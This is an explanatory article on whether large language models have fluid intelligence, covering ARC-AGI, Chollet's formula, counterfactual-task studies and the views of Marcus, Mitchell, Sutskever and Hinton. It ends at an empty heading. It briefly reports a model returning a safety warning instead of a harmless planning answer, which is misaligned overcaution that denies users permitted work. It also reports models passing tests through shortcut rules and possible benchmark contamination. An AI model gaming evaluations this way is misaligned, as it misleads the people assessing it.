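# Do large language models have fluid intelligence, or only memorized and interpolated skills?

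## What fluid intelligence means and how to test a language model for it

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new kinds of problems without having already learned a skill for them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. Researchers disagree about whether these programs have any fluid intelligence or only a very large stock of remembered answers and practised procedures. Part of the difficulty is measuring it, because almost any problem given to a language model resembles something in the text it learned from.

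The term "fluid intelligence" comes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who in 1943 divided general intelligence into a fluid part and a crystallized part. Crystallized skill is knowledge or procedure acquired earlier and applied to familiar problems, such as vocabulary or school algebra. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) shows from the two men's letters that Cattell had adopted Donald Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B" and renamed them. Fluid intelligence peaks at around 27 and then slowly falls, while crystallized skill keeps growing, holds through most of adulthood and declines after about 65. Psychologists often measure fluid intelligence with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a wordless test in which the test-taker works out the pattern in a set of drawings and picks the missing piece.

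John Horn, Cattell's student and collaborator, illustrated the difference with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them (an even number) have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who knows algebra writes *x* for the one-legged patients, counts *x* shoes for them and 2 × (100 − *x*)/2 for the others, and gets 100. Horn imagined a boy too young for algebra who also gets 100, by reasoning that if half the two-legged people have no shoes, the shoes must average one per person.

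*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that the AI field has debated general intelligence largely without reference to this research. One exception is a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which bases its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full breadth of human ability) on a later version of Cattell and Horn's theory.

### Why a correct answer settles so little

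Developers make a base model by training a neural network to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous quantity of text. After each error, training slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights stay fixed once training ends, and the model answers a question by repeatedly predicting what comes next, without extended reasoning. A reasoning model is a base model trained further, largely by reinforcement learning. During this training, it writes a long chain of reasoning before answering problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened. The resulting model can try an idea on a particular problem, detect that it fails and try another. This is one form of test-time adaptation, which means work done on a particular problem after training, by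 reasoning, search or updating the model's weights.

If a language model answers 100 to Horn's puzzle, the answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. The puzzle is easy to find online, so the model may have reproduced an answer from its training data. It may instead have interpolated, which means answering a new case by blending patterns from similar training cases, here other puzzles about patients and shoes. It may have set up the algebra, which is crystallized skill. Or it may have found the boy's shortcut with nothing similar to draw on.

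Changing the puzzle helps somewhat. With 60 patients the answer is 60, and a model that gets this right has done more than recite, though it may still have blended or used algebra. If a third of the two-legged patients go barefoot instead of half, the answer depends on how many patients have one leg, and a model that still answers 100 has matched the wording without solving the problem. This failure is fairly good evidence of shallow matching, at least on that problem, but a correct answer has several possible explanations.

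Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, makes successes even harder to interpret. Psychologists face a milder version of this problem when someone has rehearsed an intelligence test, since a person has read far less than these models have been trained on. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel objects that outsiders cannot search the training data of the leading models and so cannot verify that a result is new. Mossel concludes that claims of human-level intelligence in these models are not properly scientific, because nobody could refute them. This conclusion goes too far if testers can write problems after the training data were collected and keep them off the internet, which is roughly how the most influential test in this debate works.

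### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published that test in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, along with a definition of what it should measure. He objected that AI researchers had been measuring skill at particular tasks, such as chess or Go, and calling it intelligence. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the test, developers can raise a system's performance with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, which hides how well the system generalizes.

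Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to its priors (what it had before it started), its experience (what it took in while learning) and the generalization difficulty of the tasks (how far they go beyond what it practised). The core of the formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

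and in symbols, with slightly simplified notation,

$$I = \operatorname{Avg}_{T}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

Here *T* is a task, θ is the level of skill reached on it and ω is the weight given to that skill's value. *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of practice that leads to that level, and *p* is its probability. *GD*, *P* and *E* stand for generalization difficulty, priors and experience. Chollet measures each of these three as an amount of information divided by the length of the shortest program that would solve the task.

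Take two programs that learn an unfamiliar board game. Both end up winning 90% of their games against the same opponent, so skill is 0.9 for each. Let both start with the same priors, 1 unit, and let the generalization difficulty be 0.5. The first program practised for 40 games and the second for 990. If ten games count as one unit of experience (a simplification, since Chollet counts relevant information and not games), the first program scores

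0.9 × 0.5 / (1 + 4) = 0.09

and the second scores

0.9 × 0.5 / (1 + 99) = 0.0045.

The first two programs would tie on wins, but by this measure the first is twenty times as intelligent. A third program, with an expert's strategy written into it, might win 90% of its games without practice, but its large priors would lower its score. If the test only repeats positions from practice, as happens with contamination, generalization difficulty is zero, so the score is zero no matter how many answers are right.

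Not everyone accepts this definition of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that such a sprawling notion reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but concedes that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. That concession is enough here, because fluid intelligence was always the narrower idea. The more serious difficulty is practical, because no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a task, and nobody outside the laboratory that built a language model knows what its experience contains. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to designing tests than as something to calculate.

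### An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, along these lines. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, plus one more input grid. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output, then produce the missing output with every cell correct. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report for a later version of the test.

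The small invented puzzle below is in the same style, with B for a blue cell, R for a red cell and a dot for an empty cell.

```
Pair 1           Pair 2           Test

B B . . .        B B . . B        . . R . R
B B . . R        . . . . .        B . . . .
. . . . .        R R R . B        B . R . R
. . R . .        . . . . .        B . . . .

gives            gives            gives
B B B            R R R R          ?
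```

Both outputs are a single row in one colour, so the solver needs a rule for the colour and a rule for the length. The output takes the colour of the largest connected shape, which is the blue square in the first pair and the red bar in the second. Choosing the more common colour would also work for the first pair, where blue outnumbers the other colour four cells to two. It fails for the second, where the output is red even though there are four blue cells and three red.

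The length of the output row is the number of shapes in the grid, which is three in the first pair and four in the second. The size of the largest shape doesn't fit, because the square in the first pair has four cells and the bar in the second has three. The test grid has five shapes, and the largest is the blue bar on the left, so the answer is a row of five blue cells. A solver who had kept to the more common colour would have answered red.

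Solving this puzzle took no schooling, but the solver had to see touching cells of one colour as a single object, count, and compare sizes. Chollet limited the puzzles to priors of this sort because developmental psychologists regard them as innate or acquired very early. They cover objects, counting, basic geometry such as symmetry and inside versus outside, and the notion that some things pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words or cultural symbols. In terms of the formula, the design is meant to keep priors small and roughly equal across solvers, and it keeps experience small by giving every puzzle its own rule and only a few examples.

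A test of fluid intelligence needs puzzles that the test-taker hasn't seen, which is harder to ensure for language models than for people. Once a puzzle and its solution are online, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then answer correctly from memory. ARC Prize therefore bases its official scores on puzzles that model developers cannot see.

Keeping the test puzzles private stops a model from memorizing the answers, but a developer can still train on very similar puzzles. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, a developer could have a model invent and solve puzzles in the ARC style, check the solutions with a program, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process, perhaps millions of times. If the private puzzles resemble the public ones, a model trained this way has little left to work out during the test. The Foundation believes that something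 like this has happened, intentionally or by accident. Its evidence is a passage of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's own colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but much weaker evidence about how it solved any given private puzzle, since a person who has done many such puzzles also learns the conventions and still has to find the rule in each new one.

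### Who stands where

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Chollet have argued that language models mostly retrieve and recombine patterns from training. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, have argued that the models reason and generalize. Many researchers at the large AI laboratories agree with Hinton and Sutskever.

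The camps have moved closer since reasoning models arrived and scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, still holds that base models can only memorize and interpolate, but it credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence". Chollet and the laboratories, at least, now disagree mainly about how much fluid intelligence reasoning models have and how far beyond their training data it extends.

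For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers, mostly academics, and collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. About 56% of students agreed, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. The survey also asked about generalization, defined as handling new types of data and situations, which is closer to fluid intelligence. About 86% of respondents considered it part of intelligence, and 54% thought current systems lacked it. Respondents were therefore almost evenly split on whether the models could generalize, although a clear majority did not agree that the models were intelligent. The respondents were volunteers, and the results are somewhat dated because the first reasoning models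 were only a few months old at the time.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, published a survey of 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder, a news site, reported that 76% of them thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A system could have some fluid intelligence and still fall well short of AGI, so this figure doesn't settle whether language models can think, although people often quote it as if it did. The survey also predates May 2026, when a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), an essay published that July, mentions the result and still describes the science of AI reasoning as far from settled.

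### Meaning and human language

Two other disputes about language models often get mixed up with this one. The first is whether the models understand meaning. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When one islander asks for help fending off a bear, the octopus has no useful reply, because it has encountered only words and never the things they refer to. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues coined "stochastic parrots" for systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Højer and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which researchers split evenly on whether text-only models could understand language in any non-trivial sense. This question is separate from fluid intelligence, because a program could solve every ARC puzzle without understanding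 any English, and one that understood English perfectly might still fail at new puzzles.

The second dispute is over whether language models explain anything about human language. Noam Chomsky argues that they do not, because they would learn real languages no more readily than languages that no human child could acquire. Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, replied in 2023 that the models learn grammar from text without the innate machinery that Chomsky's theories require, and so are evidence against those theories. Either could be right whether or not language models have fluid intelligence.

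### Why forecasts depend on the answer

If language models have only crystallized skill, their abilities should grow in fields where developers supply training material. The ARC Prize Foundation takes roughly this view even of reasoning models. It expects them to automate a field when the base model has enough knowledge of it and a program can check the answers exactly. A forecaster who accepts this view should watch where companies are spending money on data and automatic checking, and should expect slower progress elsewhere. If the models have substantial fluid intelligence, they could develop abilities in fields nobody had prepared them for, and this method would not predict them.

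Asking experts for dates does not solve the problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. It also notes that the answers change substantially with the wording of the question, and that the experts have no track record on this kind of forecast.

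The same uncertainty makes risk harder to assess. Developers can learn a good deal from testing a model on known dangerous tasks if it can only do what it has practised, but less if it can work out something new when it meets an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a safeguard. Many researchers worry most about self-improving AI, where the question is whether a model can find research methods that its training did not contain. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

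Models that lack fluid intelligence could still do harm. The ARC Prize Foundation has doubts about how far the models can adapt, but it expects AI agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. Crystallized skill in enough fields could bring about that change, and some of those fields are dangerous.

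## The case that language models retrieve and recombine what they learned

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalize well near their training data and unreliably beyond it. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. The network could then copy even numbers it had never seen, but when he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it produced 1110. A person would probably have concluded from the same examples that the task was to copy. Marcus thinks language models have the same weakness, and that it shows less often because their training data cover many more cases.

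Melanie Mitchell objects that a model may reach correct answers through shortcuts instead of abstract reasoning. A shortcut is a pattern that fits the examples but isn't the abstraction the test was meant to measure. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) defined abstract reasoning as inducing a rule from limited experience and applying it to new situations, which is close to fluid intelligence. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, similarly holds that a model asked for a plan retrieves something resembling the plans in its training data, without working out whether the steps would succeed.

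Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, argues that errors compound when a model writes one word at a time. If each word has a small chance *e* of being a fatal mistake, an answer of *n* words is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. The usual reply is that few mistakes are fatal, because a reasoning model can check and correct its work.

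Outsiders can't search the training data, so researchers have tested Marcus's claim indirectly. They take tasks that models do well and change them so that the method still works but the familiar answer is wrong.

### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered eleven tasks in this way. For example, they swapped the knights and bishops in chess and invented a version of the Python programming language that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in an unusual base, such as base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten as in ordinary base 10 arithmetic.

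In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the answer is 100. The right-hand column adds up to nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so one does the same. Anyone who understands carrying can do this, though it takes more care than usual.

GPT-4, the strongest of the four models tested, got these percentages right:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
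|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step instructions | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Told to think step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Missing the instruction about the base doesn't fully explain GPT-4's errors, because it was right 90% of the time when Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes after a given one in base 9. It also added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer in text. This is good evidence that its accuracy depended partly on how often each kind of sum appeared in its training data.

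The bottom row is more favourable to the model. Sixteen examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. This looks like quick learning, but the examples may only have prompted GPT-4 to use a procedure it already had. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They did not test people, but supposed that people could handle the altered tasks given enough time. GPT-4 had little opportunity to revise its work, while later reasoning models can revise theirs.

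*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) criticizes these tasks as too easy in one respect, because the prompt states the new rule and the model has nothing hidden to infer. On the paper's altered maths problems, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, solved 93.1% when it only had to apply a stated change, but 68.6% when it first had to work out an unstated fact from what had happened.

These models are now old. A similar test from July 2026, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, placed Claude, GPT and Gemini models in imaginary worlds with different laws of physics. In one of these, Decay World, each model made five attempts at a three-stage test, and none of the 15 attempts passed every stage. The first stage tested whether the model could find the world's law. Claude passed it four times, GPT twice and Gemini once. The most common failure at this stage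 was describing the decay in each area separately without recognizing that one law governed all of them.

The zero understates how well the models did. None of their 60 predictions got the direction of a change wrong, though 23 had the right direction and the wrong ratio. The models had evidently taken in the new law to some extent, but could not apply it accurately throughout.

### Changed numbers and disguised names

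For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school word problems into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers without changing the reasoning. The models' accuracy varied from version to version and tended to fall when the numbers changed. It fell further when the researchers added an irrelevant clause. For example, if a shop sells 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and four of Tuesday's apples are small, it has still sold 27 apples. A model that subtracts the four has probably applied a pattern learned from problems in which every number matters.

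Newer models are much better at avoiding such traps. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many of them trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model tested. Nine people are a small sample, but people no longer have the large advantage that made such questions popular with sceptics.

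Kambhampati's group tested language models by changing the words of a planning problem while keeping its structure. In Blocksworld, a standard exercise in planning research, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. *PlanBench* (2022) adds versions that replace the names of the blocks and actions with misleading words or random strings. To a conventional planning program, the original and disguised versions are identical. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the disguise should reveal whether a model reasons abstractly or relies on what the names ordinarily mean. The best model of that time found the shortest plan in only 8 of 600 problems disguised with misleading words.

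*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) includes a prompt for the disguised version, in which picking up a block becomes "attack object". The block must have nothing on top of it and be on the table, and the hand must be empty, but the prompt gives these conditions as "Province object, Planet object, Harmony". Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro returned a safety warning instead of a plan for one of these problems, presumably because of words like "attack".

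According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% when the names were misleading and 37.3% when they were random strings. Earlier models had solved a few percent with misleading names and none with random strings. Kambhampati can cite the 60-point drop as evidence of retrieval, since only the names had changed. But retrieval alone doesn't easily explain how o1-preview solved more than a third of the problems with random strings.

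People also rely on familiar content. In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the test-taker must say which cards to turn over to check that every vowel has an even number behind it. The answer is E and 7, and only about one person in ten gets it. Most people succeed when the rule is about the legal drinking age and the cards show drinks and ages, though the logic is the same. When a model does worse on disguised problems, this shows that it relies on familiar content, but so do people, and failing Wason's puzzle isn't usually taken to mean that a person can't reason. To show that models rely on familiar content more than people do, researchers would have to give people the same disguised problems and enough time to solve them.

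### Longer and longer puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, made puzzles harder by increasing their size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without extended reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. The models without extended reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models delay this collapse but don't prevent it.

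*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a rebuttal written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, objects that the test treated failures to write out a long answer as failures to reason. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. A model may reach its output limit before it can list them all. The rebuttal recommends accepting other forms of answer, which could include a short program that prints the moves. It also points out that some of the puzzles were impossible. For example, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers when the boat holds three.

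Long answers are prone to error even when they fit within the output limit. A solver who knows the procedure but makes one unnoticed mistake per thousand moves on average would finish ten disks correctly about 36% of the time and fifteen disks almost never. This is LeCun's argument that errors compound, and it applies equally to a person who doesn't check their work. The Tower of Hanoi also has a well-known solution, so carrying it out at length tests crystallized skill. The collapse shows that the models of early 2025 were poor at executing long procedures without tools, but it is weak evidence about whether they could solve a new kind of problem.

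Faulty questions are common in other tests too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts found flaws in all six physics benchmarks they examined. These flaws accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited, and the models were much better at physics than their published scores suggested.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Testing Mitchell's claim about shortcuts requires looking at how models reach their correct answers. Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles each based on one simple concept, such as inside and outside. They asked three reasoning models to solve 480 puzzles and state the rule they had used. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended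 one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. Several of the unintended rules relied on the size of the numbers that represent colours when models receive the grids as text.

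OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the puzzles right when it could run Python code, slightly more than the 73% people got. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The 7% figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. When the models received pictures instead of numbers, their accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. For example, o3 solved only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%.

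This is fairly strong evidence for Mitchell's view that a score may not reveal that a model used a shortcut. It is weaker evidence for retrieval, because a model that invents an odd rule to fit three unfamiliar examples has worked something out on the spot. The comparison with people also isn't quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures without the code numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given numbers would take the same shortcuts.

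Three of the researchers later tested newer models on whether they could use a rule in several ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Besides the usual answer, each model had to:

- write the rule as a program
- tell valid examples from faulty ones
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

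GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got the usual answer right on 84% to 89% of puzzles. When they also had to pass all five extra tests, all five models solved only 21% to 58% of puzzles. On 50 new handmade puzzles, they solved 1% to 8% by that stricter standard.

Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort, and they did not give people the five tests, one of which requires programming. The finding that models often wrote a correct program for a rule and then contradicted it on other tests is harder to dismiss. But each test began in a fresh conversation, so the model had to find the rule again every time. It may have found the rule once and missed it the next time, which would show unreliable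 reasoning but not necessarily a lack of reasoning.

### An old test and a fresh equivalent

If a model has memorized a published test, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generated 1,600 new ConceptARC-style puzzles, which they checked by hand. Eight reasoning models averaged 54.4% on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31.2% on the new ones.

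Contamination could explain the 23-point gap, but so could the new puzzles being harder. In the original counting puzzles, for example, the answer is usually a separate bar, while the new ones lay coloured stripes over the grid. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on both sets. Mondorf and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out contamination, which seems right. All eight models tested were ones anyone can download, and the strongest commercial models might do better.

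Each new puzzle also came with ten test grids instead of the usual few, which made it easier to measure how consistently a model solved it. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. Marcus would expect this if the model had learned a partial rule that worked only on some grids, but the same result could occur if the model had learned the right rule and made mistakes applying it.

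Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity as it processed the examples. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar activity even when they looked quite different. Controlling for visual similarity barely changed this result in the middle layers. The model seems to represent something more abstract than how the grids look, but the researchers have not shown that it uses this information to solve the puzzles.

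### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The best models of late 2026 can still fail at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary questions in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all the variants correctly on repeated tries, their average fell to 86%.

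The same five models could solve every group when given four tries, so they had the ability but did not use it consistently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that miscounts mugs may have misread the picture, which is different from being unable to handle a new kind of question. Most of these failures have little to do with fluid intelligence, though Marcus is right that the models are unreliable in surprising places.

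Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and if the failure would look absurd to a person. Their results therefore exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A test built from questions that models usually answer correctly and people get wrong, which could include Wason's cards, would make people look unreliable.

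## The case that language models reason and generalize

Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton agree with the sceptics that language models learn by predicting the next word. They argue that a model can't predict the next word well without learning to reason.

Sutskever set out the argument in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation that Thompson (2023) transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. He imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot, in which the detective names the criminal on the last page. A model that can predict the name has presumably followed the clues. Sutskever described text as "a projection of the world" and thought that a model trained to predict it would learn about the people and events behind it. At Stanford the following month, he called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding" (Stanford eCorner, 2023).

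OpenAI once trained a small network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its artificial neurons came to track whether a review was favourable.

But a model doesn't necessarily learn everything that would help it predict. During training, a model that gives probability *p* to the correct next word has a loss of log₂(1/*p*) bits on that word. If a novel has six suspects and the model gives each the same probability, its loss on the culprit's name is about 2.6 bits. A model that rules out three suspects because characters like them are usually innocent lowers that loss to 1.6 bits without using any clues. Even the full 2.6 bits, averaged over a novel of 100,000 words, is less than 0.00003 bits per word, so learning grammar and stock phrases reduces the loss far more than learning to identify the culprit. Deduction also helps predict many other passages, and these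 gains add up, but the argument doesn't show how much deduction a particular model has learned.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed that a network can predict well without an accurate model of the world. They trained one on directions from New York taxi journeys. Its turns were almost always legal, but the map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist, and it performed poorly on detours.

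Sutskever has become more critical of the models. In an earlier interview with Patel, a podcaster, he disputed the claim that a model trained to predict human text could never surpass human performance. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he said that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this "super obvious". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does nearly as well after 100. He thought the second would probably have the better career, and he likened the models to the first because companies train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

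Chollet's formula would rank the two students the same way. Sutskever also doubted that evolution explains people's advantage in mathematics and coding, because both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He suspected that people have a better way of learning, and that machines could have it too. But his claim that the models generalize poorly is weaker than the claim that they only memorize.

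### Hinton's compost heap

Hinton's argument is about how models store knowledge. He asked GPT-4, before it could search the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, though on very different scales of time and energy. A compost heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb produces neutrons faster as the number of neutrons grows.

In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton explained why he thought GPT-4 had understood the analogy during training. He estimated that such a model has about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, but has to hold thousands of times more knowledge than one person. He argued that the efficient way to store that much is to encode the idea of a chain reaction once, and then record how each example differs. In another interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he called the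 view that models merely regurgitate text "completely wrong".

Compression is a good reason to expect language models to learn abstractions. GPT-4's compost answer is weaker evidence, because the question implied a likeness and outsiders can't check whether the comparison was in the training data. An abstraction learned in training is still crystallized knowledge, so the test of fluid intelligence is whether the model can use it on a new kind of problem.

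Hinton also argues that networks can do better than their training data. He trained one to recognize handwritten digits using examples of which half had the wrong label, and its error rate was still 5% or less. But if the wrong labels are random, only about 6% of the images of a 7 are given any particular wrong label, while half are correctly labeled "7". A network that blends the labels of similar images will therefore answer correctly, so this result is compatible with interpolation.

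### Learning from examples in the prompt

Researchers who expect larger models to keep gaining abilities, often called the scaling camp, point to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could do this for translation, arithmetic and many other tasks. Given a definition of the invented word "farduddle" (to jump up and down really fast), it used the word in a sensible sentence. After a few worked examples, it added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not memorized most of the answers.

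Proponents of scaling see in-context learning as a general ability to learn, but the examples in a prompt may only help the model select a skill it already has. Sewon Min and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) by giving the examples random labels, such as calling a glowing film review negative. Accuracy barely fell, so the models had evidently not learned the task from the labels. But in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues consistently reversed the labels, and the largest models often followed the reversed rule while small ones ignored it. Larger models can apparently learn a simple new rule from the prompt, at least when it contradicts one they already know.

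Learning something longer and more complicated this way is harder. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test that measures whether models improve with experience at a complex board game. The results suggest that they struggle to improve.

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, argued that GPT-4's answers to unusual questions showed early signs of general intelligence. Critics objected that nobody outside OpenAI could check how unusual the questions were.

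### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Analogies are a more direct test, since psychologists have long used them to measure fluid intelligence. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including a digit version of Raven's matrices that they had written themselves. GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most kinds. One kind used strings of letters, such as asking what *i j k l* should change to if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*. The answer is *i j k m*, because the last letter moves forward by one.

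Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that this depended on the familiar alphabet. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they supplied a shuffled alphabet with each problem. If the alphabet begins *x k a r t f p* and *x k a r* changes to *x k a t*, then *k a r t* should change to *k a r f*. A solver using the ordinary alphabet would answer *k a r u*. People did about as well with shuffled alphabets as with the normal one, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell tested people on the same problems as the models, which Wu and colleagues had not done with their base-9 sums.

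Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence From Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that the shuffled problems require keeping track of positions in a list, which language models do badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the problems about as well as people did. The code handled the positions, but GPT-4 still had to work out which rule to program.

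Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated part of this objection and checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet. The models had difficulty combining that step with the analogy. On balance, the reply makes a good case that GPT-4 could find the rule, but the original experiment still shows that it applied the rule much less reliably to unfamiliar material. All of these models answered without the extended reasoning that later ones use.

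### Looking inside the network

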